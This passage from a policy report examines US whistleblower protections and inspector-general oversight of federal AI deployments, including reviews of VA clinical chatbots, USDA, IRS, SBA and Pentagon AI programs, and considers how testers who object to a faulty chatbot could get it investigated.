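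### OSC and the appeals board since 2025

Borges's lawyers addressed their letter to Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who was also acting special counsel because Trump had fired the Senate-confirmed special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, on February 7, 2025.

Dellinger was less than a year into a five-year term. Congress had allowed presidents to remove a special counsel only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the email dismissing him cited none of these. A federal judge put him back in office and later ruled the firing unlawful. While he was back in office, he persuaded the appeals board to suspend the firing of thousands of Agriculture Department employees. An appeals court allowed his removal on March 5, and he dropped his case the next day.

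The public sees few of the disclosures OSC declines to refer, so it is hard to tell whether the office has since become less willing to refer them. The risk is clear, though, because the special counsel must decide whether a senior official's conduct deserves an investigation, and the president who appointed that official can apparently now remove the special counsel at will.

Employees who suffer retaliation normally complain to OSC first. If OSC does not act, they can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order an agency to reinstate them. Trump fired Cathy Harris, one of the board's three members, in February 2025, and another member retired. For months, the board lacked the two members it needs to decide appeals. The Senate restored a quorum in October by confirming James Woodruff, and an appeals court upheld Harris's removal in December.

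The Merit Systems Protection Board can be slow even when it is functioning. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), Chambers won reinstatement more than six years after she lost her job. No one testing an AI system can expect a similar ruling while the deployment is still in question.

Some senior staff may lose access to OSC's help with retaliation. A rule that took effect on March 9, 2026, lets the government move career employees who influence policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, where agencies can dismiss them more easily. The rule could affect about 50,000 people, according to an estimate cited by the think tank EPI, but the president must issue a separate order to move any positions. Under OPM's *Prohibited Personnel Practices for Schedule Policy/Career Employees*, staff in this category cannot ask OSC to correct a reprisal, because their own agencies enforce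 the ban on reprisals.

OPM argues that the rule makes policy staff accountable while keeping the prohibition on retaliation. POGO replies that protections are symbolic if agencies police themselves. POGO seems right about the employees most likely to need protection, because they may be accusing the leaders of the agency that judges their complaint. A head of responsible AI could plausibly hold a policy position covered by the rule. She could apparently still report a dangerous system to OSC and trigger an investigation, but she would have to trust her own agency not to punish her.

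### Resigning or going to the press

Resigning does not oblige anyone to respond. Matthew Johnson's departure from the Pentagon drew attention to his memos about Grok, but the department did not have to answer them. A former employee can still file with OSC, which can order an investigation, but loses access to records and colleagues. An employee who plans to leave is therefore usually better off making the disclosure first, as Borges did.

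Going to the press can produce a much faster result. In July 2003, Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, learned that the government planned to take marshals off some long-distance flights to save on hotels, even though it had just warned of a possible hijacking plot. He complained to his supervisor and the inspector general's office without success, then told a reporter. After an outcry in Congress, the government reversed the decision within about a day.

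MacLean's agency fired him in 2006 after discovering that he was the source. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 2015 because he had broken an agency regulation, not a law that specifically prohibited the disclosure. His disclosure to the press helped passengers almost immediately, but he spent years fighting for his job.

An unclassified disclosure to a reporter can have the same protection as one to a supervisor, unless a law specifically prohibits it. Passing classified test results to a reporter has no such protection and may be a crime. The Journal's article on Grok, which relied on unnamed officials, led to Warren's letter within about three weeks. The article didn't stop the deployment, and investigators can't easily question unnamed officials.

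### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the House has a matching bill. It would protect employees and contractors, mainly at AI companies, who report certain security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The protection would cover reports to federal officials, Congress or their own managers.

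The bill would fill a gap, because an engineer at a company with no government contract may have no federal protection for reporting a danger if no law has been broken. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and eventually sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The employer could not use an arbitration agreement to keep the case out of court.

The bill would do less for the chatbot's testers, who already have protection as civil servants. The Labor Department would investigate whether a company had punished an employee, but the bill would not require anyone to investigate the AI system. The bill also keeps the phrase "substantial and specific danger", so an engineer would probably still need to show more than a failed test.

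Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

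## Inspectors general: powers, triggers and independence

When OSC refers a disclosure, the accused agency investigates itself. An inspector general (IG) uses her own staff, chooses her own questions and can open a case without first finding a "substantial likelihood" of wrongdoing. An objector who persuades an IG to take the case will therefore probably get a more independent investigation. But an IG can usually decline the case, and the agency can reject her recommendations.

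### From complaint to report

If the chatbot's testers send their results to their agency's inspector general (IG) hotline, the IG's office could open an audit, pass the complaint to the agency's managers or close it. The Inspector General Act, now part of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, lets each IG make whatever investigations she judges "necessary or desirable". She must keep the testers' names confidential unless disclosure is unavoidable. Managers may not punish the testers for complaining, unless the testers knew the complaint was false or didn't care whether it was true.

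An IG can also start a project on her own initiative or in response to a letter from senators. She can decline such a request, but has good reason to take it seriously when it comes from the leaders of a committee that oversees her agency. Congress can also require a particular audit by law.

If the IG takes the case, her office normally sends the agency a memo announcing the project and its objective. Her staff then collect records and interview the testers, the program head and perhaps the vendor. They write a draft report, and managers usually get a few weeks to comment before the office publishes the final version with their response. The comment period lets the agency correct mistakes, but it also gives the program head an incentive to fix the chatbot quietly so that the response can say the problem is solved.

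The IG must send any recommendation for corrective action to the agency head, the relevant congressional committees and whoever requested the work. The IG must also post it online, without any legally confidential material, within three days of sending the final version to the agency head. The testers' warning, which the program head could have left in an unpublished file, might then reach Congress and the public.

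### What an IG can compel

An IG has a right to see all of her agency's records about the programs she oversees. Only a statute that expressly mentions IGs can limit this right. She can also question people under oath and go directly to the agency head.

An inspector general cannot subpoena a federal agency. If officials unreasonably withhold a document, the U.S. Code requires her to report them to the agency head, which is little help when the agency head is withholding it. She must also describe any such resistance in her regular reports to Congress, so the agency risks embarrassment.

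| Evidence | Most IGs | Pentagon IG |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's own records | Right of access, but no subpoena | The same, unless the defense secretary bars access |
| A company's records | Subpoena that a court can enforce | The same |
| Testimony from federal employees | No subpoena | No subpoena |
| Testimony from contractors and former employees | Generally no subpoena | Subpoena, after seven days' notice to the attorney general |

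In an inquiry into Grok, the Pentagon's IG could subpoena xAI's test results and its engineers. She could also compel Matthew Johnson to testify about his memos, provided he no longer works for the government. But she could not subpoena the officials who approved Grok. Employees generally have a duty to cooperate with an IG and can face discipline if they refuse, but the threat of discipline is weakest against the head of the department.

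### The defense secretary's power to stop an investigation

The U.S. *IG Act of 1978* established that an agency head normally cannot prevent an IG from starting or finishing an investigation. The Pentagon is an exception. Its IG works under the defense secretary's "authority, direction, and control" when an inquiry requires information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary can forbid such an inquiry if he decides that national security requires him to. The treasury secretary has a similar power.

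Some control of this kind is needed, since an auditor who circulates a draft about next week's air strikes could get pilots killed. Congress also made the power awkward to use. Within 30 days, the IG must tell several congressional committees that the secretary has intervened, and the secretary then has another 30 days to give them his reasons.

An investigation of Grok on classified networks could easily fall within these categories, because the military uses Grok for planning and in its targeting software. Hegseth could therefore block an inquiry into a deployment that his own strategy encouraged. He would have to justify the block to the armed services committees, but nothing in the U.S. Code lets them overrule him. An inquiry into Grok on GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified information, would be harder to block.

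### The seven-day letter

An IG who discovers "particularly serious or flagrant problems" must report them to the agency head immediately. The agency head then has seven calendar days to send the report to Congress and can attach comments, but has no power under the U.S. Code to withhold it.

This *seven-day letter* is the fastest way for an IG to bring in Congress, and IGs seldom use it. In October 2019, Charles Sheehan, the acting IG at the Environmental Protection Agency, sent one because the administrator's chief of staff had refused to cooperate fully with two inquiries. The administrator forwarded it to Congress with a legal opinion that disputed the scope of the duty to cooperate.

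Sheehan was complaining about obstruction, which an IG can document within days. The danger of an AI system is harder to establish that quickly. If the testers gave the IG the chatbot's 52 wrong answers, her staff would still want to check the questions, look at how caseworkers handle its mistakes and ask whether the vendor had updated the model. She might reasonably decide that a 13 percent error rate is serious but not flagrant. Evidence that a manager had deleted the failed tests would make a seven-day letter much more likely.

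The letter still does not stop the chatbot, which stays in use even if a committee that receives the letter calls the agency head to a hearing.

### Recommendations do not bind

An IG can recommend that the agency withdraw the chatbot, but she cannot order it to. The agency head has six months from an audit report to decide what to do about each recommendation, and 12 months from the report to finish doing it. If the agency misses the second deadline, the IG must list the matter in her semiannual reports until the agency acts. The agency is not fined and can keep using the chatbot.

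The agency head can also decide that no action is necessary, and under the U.S. Code that decision completes the matter. An agency could therefore have a high completion rate even if it rejected some recommendations.

There is a good reason for this weakness, because an IG who makes management's decisions cannot easily stay independent of management. If she could switch off a benefits system, she would share responsibility for the resulting backlog and would later have to audit the results of her own order. The agency does owe her a decision on each finding, which the testers could not demand from the official who overruled them.

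### Two measures of speed

In March 2025, Hegseth posted the timing of planned air strikes in Yemen to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, had accidentally added the editor of *The Atlantic* to the group. After the magazine revealed this, Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, sent the Pentagon's acting IG, Steven Stebbins, a letter dated March 26 asking him to investigate. Stebbins opened an evaluation about a week later and released the report on December 4, just over eight months after the request.

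Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. Some of the messages had disappeared from the app, so the investigators relied partly on the magazine's published copy. They found that he had sent sensitive operational information from his personal phone a few hours before the strikes, which violated department policy and could have endangered the mission and the pilots. But they accepted that he had the authority to declassify the information. Hegseth called the report a "total exoneration".

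That claim is hard to reconcile with the finding that Hegseth broke policy and created a risk to pilots. His authority to declassify is a good defense against the charge that he leaked secrets, but it doesn't make a personal phone safe. Even so, the report recommended only that US Central Command review how it marks classified information. A companion report recommended better training on messaging apps. The investigation established what had happened, but it led to no penalty for Hegseth.

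The other case moved more slowly. On October 17, 2025, senators asked Stebbins to examine the deployment of troops to American cities. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Durbin (2025), they called this use of the military unconstitutional and warned that it could harm readiness, morale and recruitment. The DoW Office of Inspector General did not announce a project until May 4, 2026, in *Evaluation of DoW Training, Equipping, and Funding of U.S. Service Members* (2026).

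The second inquiry took 199 days to open, compared with about a week for the first. A government shutdown accounts for less than four weeks of the difference. The Signal request also had the support of the Republican who chaired the committee overseeing the Pentagon, which probably helped. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but an objector should prefer a request signed by members of both parties.

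The office also changed the question by leaving legality, the senators' most serious complaint, out of its objective. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *Federal watchdog to review ‘effectiveness’ of National Guard deployment to Chicago*, that objective was to determine how effectively the department had planned and carried out the deployments, and how they had affected readiness. Task & Purpose reported that an earlier IG review of troops on the southern border did set out to examine whether their use was lawful, so IGs can examine legality.

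ArcaMax noted that the memo did not include a timeline for the work or a method for measuring effectiveness. The office said it might revise the objective as it went along. It does not appear to have published a final report.

A similar shift could easily happen with AI. Testers might ask whether an official should have approved a chatbot that gave wrong answers, but get an audit of whether the agency kept a complete inventory of its AI. They can make this less likely by asking a narrow question that records can answer, such as whether the signing official had seen the test results.

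If the benefits agency's IG worked as fast as the Pentagon's IG did in the Signal review, she would publish her report after about 180 working days. At 1,000 questions a day, the chatbot would have given about 23,400 wrong answers by then. The agency could take another year to carry out a recommendation it had accepted. The IG could publish an interim alert if she found something urgent, but the agency would not have to follow the alert or her final recommendations.

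### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. They received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

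A president may remove an IG, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice. In 2022, after Trump had removed several IGs during his first term, Congress strengthened this rule by also requiring detailed reasons specific to the case. When Trump removed IGs in his second term, he gave neither the notice nor the reasons. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to ask him for both. According to CBS News, he had not responded eight months later.

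Storch and seven other IGs sued. On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act, but she refused to reinstate them. To get an injunction, they had to show *irreparable harm*, meaning harm that money could not later repair. If they had been reinstated, Trump could have sent Congress a proper notice and removed them again after 30 days. Reyes concluded that their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025).

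Reyes's reasoning makes sense if only the IGs are harmed, but the notice period also protects Congress. Congress could use those 30 days to ask what an IG was investigating and whether that was why the president wanted the IG gone. By the time Reyes ruled, eight months had passed and Trump had nominated replacements at five of the agencies, so putting Storch back for a month would not have given Congress that chance again.

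Reyes did not decide whether the notice rule is constitutional or whether the IGs could get other remedies, such as back pay. She paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which was about Trump's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member.

### What *Slaughter* means for inspectors general

The Court ruled 6–3 on June 29, 2026, that Congress could not limit the president to removing the commissioners "for cause", such as neglect of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, all executive power belongs to the president, so he must be able to remove at will the officers who exercise it.

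The decision does not settle the IGs' case, because they never had that kind of protection. A president can already remove an IG for any reason he puts in writing. The government can argue that making him wait 30 days and explain himself also burdens a power that *Slaughter* describes very broadly. Eric Soskin, a former Transportation Department IG, filed a brief on the government's side.

The IGs can reply that a delay is not a veto and that their job differs from the commission's. The Court stressed that the commission makes binding rules and brings cases against private parties, while an IG mostly investigates her own agency and makes recommendations. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because IGs can subpoena companies and some of their agents can make arrests.

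The Court also left open how far Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under the supervision of other officials. IGs might argue that they qualify, since the law places them under the general supervision of their agency heads. It is hard to predict whether the courts would agree.

After the *Slaughter* ruling, Reyes revived the case. On July 20, 2026, she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling on the law without a trial, and to schedule a conference for the week of August 24. No later decision appears to be public. The IGs might still win a declaration that their removal was unlawful, or some back pay, but they look very unlikely to return to office.

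A president who follows the procedure can remove an IG within about a month, as was already true before *Slaughter*. Neither the benefits program head nor the agency head can dismiss the IG who investigates the program head. This gives an objector a real advantage over asking the Chief AI Officer, but the advantage is much smaller if the White House itself wants the system in use, as it reportedly did when it pressed GSA to restore Grok.

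The White House can also pressure IGs through their funding. In October 2025, OMB withheld funds from the IGs' shared council, and several IG websites and their online hotline forms temporarily went offline. An IG can tell Congress if the president's proposed budget would "substantially inhibit" her work, but that safeguard does not cover money that Congress has approved but OMB withholds.

### Hegseth's September 2025 memo

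On September 30, 2025, Hegseth told an audience of generals and admirals that he was overhauling an IG process that complainers had "weaponized". He promised "no more frivolous complaints, no more anonymous complaints, no more repeat complainants", and signed a memo on IG reform the same day.

The memo appears narrower than the speech. It mainly covers deciding within seven days whether complaints are credible, closing those that are not, tracking people who complain repeatedly, and updating both sides every 14 days.

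Hegseth's main reason was that investigations take too long and damage people who have done nothing wrong. This is a fair complaint, because an open investigation can hold up an officer's promotion or retirement for a year or more, even if it clears him. Regular updates would also help complainants, who often hear nothing for months.

Critics, including Democratic senators and advocates for victims of sexual assault in the military, objected that the changes would discourage people from reporting misconduct. Someone in a small unit might complain only if she can stay anonymous. Someone who complains three times may be a nuisance or may have a problem that nobody has fixed. Critics also pointed out that Hegseth was changing the rules while the Pentagon's IG was still investigating his use of Signal.

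The seven-day screen could be a problem especially for complaints about AI. A tester with 400 scored questions can show credible evidence at once, but a sergeant who has watched a targeting tool mistake farm trucks for missile launchers may have only her memory of three incidents. The logs that would prove the pattern are on a system she can't search. Finding them is the investigator's job, but a strict screener might close the complaint before anyone looked.

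The memo probably most affects the IGs of the Army, Navy and Air Force, who answer to the leaders of their services. The Pentagon-wide IG has more protection because the Inspector General Act, not a secretary's memo, gives her the authority to receive complaints and decide what to investigate. An objector worried about the new rules is therefore probably better off using the Pentagon-wide hotline.

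There seem to be no published figures on the memo's effects. A drop in complaints would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that fewer people were making frivolous claims or that more people were afraid to complain. A better test would be whether investigators confirm a larger share of complaints, and whether they have stopped receiving the kind of anonymous complaints they would once have confirmed.

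### Do acting IGs do less?

The dismissals left many offices under acting IGs, usually the dismissed IGs' deputies. An acting IG has the same legal powers, but she may hesitate to open a difficult case if she wants the permanent job or expects a successor to drop it.

There is little evidence that vacancies reduce output. In a survey that GAO published in 2018, IGs and their staff generally reported that vacancies had not much affected their ability to do their work. This is weak evidence that vacancies do little harm, because people who run an office during a vacancy are unlikely to report that they ran it badly. Counting reports would not show whether vacancies matter either, because an office that avoids contentious investigations can still publish many audits of routine matters such as travel expenses.

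Individual cases suggest that acting IGs can be bold. Stebbins was an acting IG when he published findings against his own secretary, and so was Sheehan when he sent the seven-day letter. Glenn Fine was performing the duties of the Pentagon's IG when he opened the review of troops at the border. Trump replaced him in April 2020, which illustrates how easily an acting IG can be removed. In 2022, Congress restricted who can serve as an acting IG, so a president must normally choose the office's own deputy or a senior official from another IG's office.

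A Senate-confirmed IG is not necessarily more independent than an acting one. The first replacement confirmed, Cheryl Mason at the Department of Veterans Affairs, had been an adviser to the secretary she would oversee. Trump's nominee at the Labor Department, Anthony D'Esposito, was a former Republican congressman. Either could prove a tough investigator, and Mason knows Veterans Affairs well. But an employee with a complaint about a system the secretary favors might have trusted the acting IG more.

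## What inspector-general reviews of AI have found and changed

At least seven inspectors general have examined their agencies' use of AI since late 2024. They found skipped safeguards, missing test records and overdue policies, and agencies accepted most of their recommendations. But no agency is known to have switched off an AI system as a result, and no inspector general has said that a review began because an official overruled an objection.

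The review at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) deserves the closest look because it is recent, public, and concerns a deployment in which leaders admitted putting speed ahead of safeguards.

### Chatbots in VA hospitals

VA gives its staff two general-purpose chatbots that they may use with patient information: VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A doctor can paste in the transcript of an appointment, ask for a clinical note and copy the result into the patient's health record.

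VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) began reviewing this practice on October 14, 2025. Cheryl Mason, a former adviser to the VA secretary, was running the office by then, so the review is some evidence that her background did not stop the office from criticizing the department.

It is hard to tell what prompted the review. VA OIG's website marks the final report, but not the January memo, as congressionally mandated. Neither document names a law, a request from Congress or a complaint.

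The investigators read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders in VA's health system and its technology office. They don't appear to have tested the chatbots or compared AI-written notes with what happened in the appointments. They used Copilot Chat, one of the two products under review, to help go through interview transcripts and documents, and checked its output against the originals.

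The first result was a memo, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which VA OIG warned that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs VA's hospitals, had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. OIG published it on January 15, three months after the review began, even though a government shutdown had stopped work for more than three weeks. OIG made no recommendations at this stage, but sent the memo to congressional committees, OMB and GAO as well as VA.

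The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on June 11. The investigators had finished analyzing their evidence on February 5, so writing the report, getting VA's comments and publishing it took another four months. The early warning took only five weeks from the last interview to publication, so an objector who needs a quick result should probably ask for one.

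Nobody could tell the investigators how many clinicians used the chatbots for patient care. The best available sample was 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for drafting notes and 17 for summarizing a patient's care. Some news outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff used the chatbots, but Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) points out that this figure seems to be the sum of the active users of two online discussion groups.

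The investigators had no error rate for VA either, and cited an outside study of AI-written clinical notes. It found that 1.5 percent of the output was false and that 44 percent of those errors could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The AI also left out 3.5 percent of the relevant sentences, and 17 percent of those omissions were major. VA's own rates could be quite different, because error rates depend heavily on the prompt and VA did not check the prompts its staff shared.

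### Why the note-taking pilot had safeguards

VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note. VA classified it as high-impact AI, so OMB's minimum practices applied, including testing before launch. Those practices did not apply to the chatbots, which VA had not classified as high-impact, even though most of the clinical prompts in the sample were requests for similar notes.

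VA's AI leaders told investigators that a chatbot was like a search engine and stressed that users were responsible for how they used it. The inspector general called the comparison flawed, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chatbot composes new text. A doctor can see where a bad search result came from, but an invented symptom in a fluent draft is much harder to spot.

Part of the explanation may be that VA classified products, while OMB's rules apply to uses. Ambient AI Scribe has one use, so it was easy to classify, but VA GPT might draft both meeting agendas and psychiatric assessments. One VA AI leader correctly noted that neither chatbot was "purpose-built" for clinical work, which is a reason to test them more carefully on that work.

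VA could have argued more plausibly that the AI's output is not a principal basis for treatment, because a doctor reads the draft and is responsible for the final note. But VA considered Ambient AI Scribe high-impact even though a doctor is also responsible for the notes that tool drafts.

The benefits chatbot's testers could make the same kind of comparison. If their agency's public inventory lists a similar tool as high-impact, the program head would have to explain why hers is different. An inspector general could investigate that question much more easily than whether a 13 percent error rate is acceptable.

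One VA leader said the aim was to cut "unnecessary levels of bureaucratic oversight" and let staff at the lowest sensible level handle the risks. The inspector general acknowledged that this matched OMB's 2025 memorandum on using AI, which tells agencies to remove needless barriers but also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk.

A reasonable argument for giving doctors quick access is that some might otherwise paste patient details into a public chatbot. But VA could have provided an approved chatbot quickly and still tested the most common clinical prompts, or tracked errors once doctors started using it.

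### The missing link to patient safety

The AI leaders introduced the chatbots without coordinating with the National Center for Patient Safety, VA's office for learning from medical mistakes. The center's AI lead told investigators that the center had met once with the health system's digital office about AI, and that its other attempts at contact had not led to a joint group.

The investigators searched VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI. They found none.

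This is weak evidence that the chatbots were safe, because the reporting system had no category for AI. Someone reporting that a patient received the wrong dose might not know that a chatbot had drafted the note that led to the error, and would probably file the report under medication. VA also could not identify afterwards which records AI had helped to write. The search could therefore have found nothing even if the chatbots had harmed many patients.

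In 2025, the center had asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the reporting system, to add AI to its list of causes. The request did not lead to a formal decision. It was the closest thing in the VA case to an internal objection, but the center wanted a way to count AI errors and had not asked anyone to withdraw the chatbots. Nothing in the inspector general's account suggests that a senior official considered and rejected a warning from the center.

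### What VA promised

The January memo had some effect before the inspector general made any recommendations. VA's AI leaders gave the patient safety center a place on a committee that assesses AI. The center planned to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to recognize and report errors involving AI. These changes are modest, but they are the clearest effect of any of the AI reviews because the inspector general credits them directly to the memo.

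The final report had three recommendations for the under secretary for health, who runs VHA:

1. **Review how staff use the chatbots now**, define which clinical uses are allowed, decide who oversees them and plan how to reduce the risks. VA concurred "in principle".
2. **Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as Ambient AI Scribe should apply to the chatbots.** VA concurred.
3. **Include AI risks in existing patient safety programs** and train staff to report them. VA concurred.

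VA did not explain its reservation about the first recommendation. In its plan, VA promises guidance on clinical use, including penalties for staff who misuse the chatbots, but doesn't mention reviewing how staff already use them. That omission matters because the investigators could not find out how widely clinicians used the chatbots.

The second recommendation was weak because VA could have satisfied it by evaluating the safeguards and then rejecting them. VA went further and promised guidance to ensure that chatbots in clinical use have performance tests, impact assessments and monitoring. If it follows through, the chatbots will have many of the same protections as Ambient AI Scribe.

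VA set a target of April 2027 for all three, 18 months after the review began and a year after OMB's deadline for applying the minimum practices to high-impact AI. The inspector general did not ask VA to suspend clinical use in the meantime.

David Shulkin, a former VA secretary who now advises healthcare companies on technology, told Task & Purpose that the January memo was not a reason for VA to stop or slow down. His position is defensible because the investigators had not identified any patient harmed by the chatbots, but VA also had no reliable way to find one.

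The officials who made these commitments may no longer be at VA to carry them out. Bureaucracy Times reported that VA's top AI official announced his departure in March and that the under secretary who signed the response resigned in July.

### Agriculture's 73 unauthorized uses

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, published by the Department of Agriculture's inspector general in May 2026, found a more basic failure. Of the 82 AI uses that the department had listed as operational in its 2024 inventory, 73 had started without an authorization to operate, which the department's own rules require for every information system. Two of the other nine lacked some of the required documents.

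The inspectors also chose eight uses that looked high-impact from their descriptions and asked to see how USDA had classified them. The chief information officer's staff had not carried out or documented the required reviews. This selection can't show how common the problem was across the department, but it covered the uses where a review was most likely to matter.

USDA had done better on requirements to appoint an official or publish a document. It had a Chief AI Officer, a compliance plan, an AI strategy and an annual inventory. But it had not updated its technology policies to cover AI, written a policy on generative AI or put in place the minimum practices for high-impact AI.

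The inspector general concluded that USDA had prioritized implementing AI over controlling it. This problem differs from an overruled objection. If a system has no security authorization, perhaps no official ever reviewed and accepted its security risks, so a worried employee may not know whom to persuade.

USDA agreed to all four recommendations. It promised a checklist for AI purchases by the end of June 2026 and a standard impact assessment by the end of September. By the end of December, it expects to finish reviewing its policies and have a new process for checking AI before it goes on the network. USDA does not seem to have announced whether it met the first two dates. Under the inspector general's terms, USDA sends proof that it has carried out the recommendations to its chief financial officer.

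The inspector general did not recommend taking the 73 uses offline. USDA's plan covers systems that already have an authorization and new systems that need one, so it is unclear what will happen to AI already running without one. Some of the 73 may have gained authorization or gone out of use since 2024.

A lack of staff could also undermine the plan, because new regulations and checklists won't provide the human oversight that OMB requires if there is nobody to do the work. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported in October that a USDA technology official doubted the department still had enough people to keep a human involved in AI decisions.

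### Tax data and small-business loans

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has its own watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking* (Bracken, 2026) reported in September that the watchdog's investigators looked for records of data testing in five AI uses and found them for only one.

IRS managers said they had checked the data in every case. They may well have, but without records, outsiders cannot verify it. The managers acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve risk decisions, but said they had not made it a priority.

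The IRS agreed to adopt a standard procedure for data checks and said it had already done so. It also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact AI by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. Cohn (2026) adds in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of AI uses.

An earlier review by the same inspector general involved a case more like the benefits chatbot. *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026) reports that the inspector general recommended in June that the IRS develop a way to measure the accuracy of the chat applications in its tax collection service. The benefits chatbot's testers have already measured its accuracy, which would save an inspector general a good deal of work.

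The inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) openly disagreed with managers about whether a pilot with Palantir, a data analysis company, was high-impact. The pilot was meant to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reports that managers did not consider it high-impact, even though the model could flag a loan as fraudulent. The pilot was also missing from the agency's AI inventory.

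SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact AI. But agreeing to improve the process did not commit the agency to reclassify the pilot, and it had announced in July that it was expanding its work with Palantir.

### Earlier audits at Justice and Homeland Security

Congress required the Justice Department's inspector general to audit AI at the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The audit, published in December 2024, predates the current OMB rules. Biometric Update's *FBI, DEA deployment of AI raises privacy, civil rights concerns* describes a backlog at the FBI's AI Ethics Council, which reviews proposed uses. In 2024, pending reviews had waited an average of 170 days.

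Officials who want faster deployment can fairly cite this figure, since a useful tool might sit unused for half a year. But the audit also found that vendors sometimes build AI into ordinary software without telling the buyer, so FBI staff could use it unknowingly and the council might never review it. The DEA's only AI tool came from outside the agency, which had little control over its design.

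Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) describes a similar audit at the Department of Homeland Security. Its inspector general praised the department for appointing a Chief AI Officer and taking stock of its AI, but identified 20 areas for improvement.

### What the Pentagon's inspector general examined

The Pentagon's inspector general decided independently to evaluate the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, a spokesperson confirmed in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon IG office shares new details about its unfolding evaluation* (2024). The original plan covered the office's policies and how it bought and developed AI. After investigators found that basic policies were overdue, they dropped the second part and said they would consider it for a future evaluation.

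In November 2024, DoD OIG published its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* work on AI governance. It found that the directive defining the AI office's responsibilities, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to four older organizations that the AI office had absorbed. Officials also disagreed with the department's chief information officer about who was responsible for "digital infrastructure".

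The investigators worried mainly that the Pentagon might not be getting the full benefits of AI, which is a legitimate concern but almost the opposite of an objection that an official is deploying AI too soon. When the Pentagon signed its contract with xAI eight months later, the inspector general had not evaluated how the AI office chose its products.

The AI office neither agreed nor disagreed with the two recommendations. It completed one by supplying a plan to carry out its AI strategy. The other called for two policy documents. Federal News Network reported that the department had finished the first, the overdue directive.

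On February 10, 2026, the inspector general issued a classified report on how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps, had integrated Maven, the targeting software that includes Grok. This was two weeks before officials confirmed the agreement to use Grok on classified networks. Because the findings are secret, the public can't tell whether the report covered the accuracy of Maven's targeting or something more routine, such as staffing.

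In June, DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a project to check which recommendations from five earlier reports were still open. The five include the Maven report and the evaluation of the AI office, so both apparently had unfinished recommendations. Of the other three, two cover quantum technologies and one covers language software at the intelligence agencies. None of the five is about Grok, and the inspector general does not appear to have published any results yet.

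### The results side by side

| Review | Months from start to report | Recommendations | Accepted | Known to be complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA chatbots | 8 (3 to the early warning) | 3 | 2 fully, 1 in principle | None by June 2026 |
| USDA | 10 | 4 | 4 | None |
| IRS data checks | Start date not public | At least 2 | All those reported | 1, according to the IRS |
| SBA | Start date not public | 6 | 6 | None |
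| FBI and DEA | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pentagon AI office | Probably 10 | 2 | Neither agreed nor disagreed | 1, and part of the other |
| Maven | Classified | Classified | Classified | Classified |

The Pentagon figure is uncertain because DoD OIG dates the start of the work to January 2023, while the project number and news coverage suggest January 2024.

The five reviews with known figures produced at least 17 recommendations, and only two are known to be complete. Fifteen of the 17 date from May 2026 or later, and agencies normally have a year to act, so the low completion count is less bad than it looks.

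The high acceptance rate also means less than it seems to, because most of the recommendations are easy to accept. They call for an agency to write a policy or set up a process, often one that OMB already required. SBA accepted every recommendation but still disputed the inspector general's view of the one system they had argued about.

### Has any review halted a system?

None of the public AI reviews halted a system or recommended halting one. A likely reason is that the inspectors general mostly checked whether agencies had followed procedures, and none appears to have measured how often an AI model was wrong. If an impact assessment is missing, an inspector general can recommend completing it, but would find it harder to justify taking a tool away from thousands of doctors for that reason alone. Testers with scored results could give an inspector general stronger evidence.

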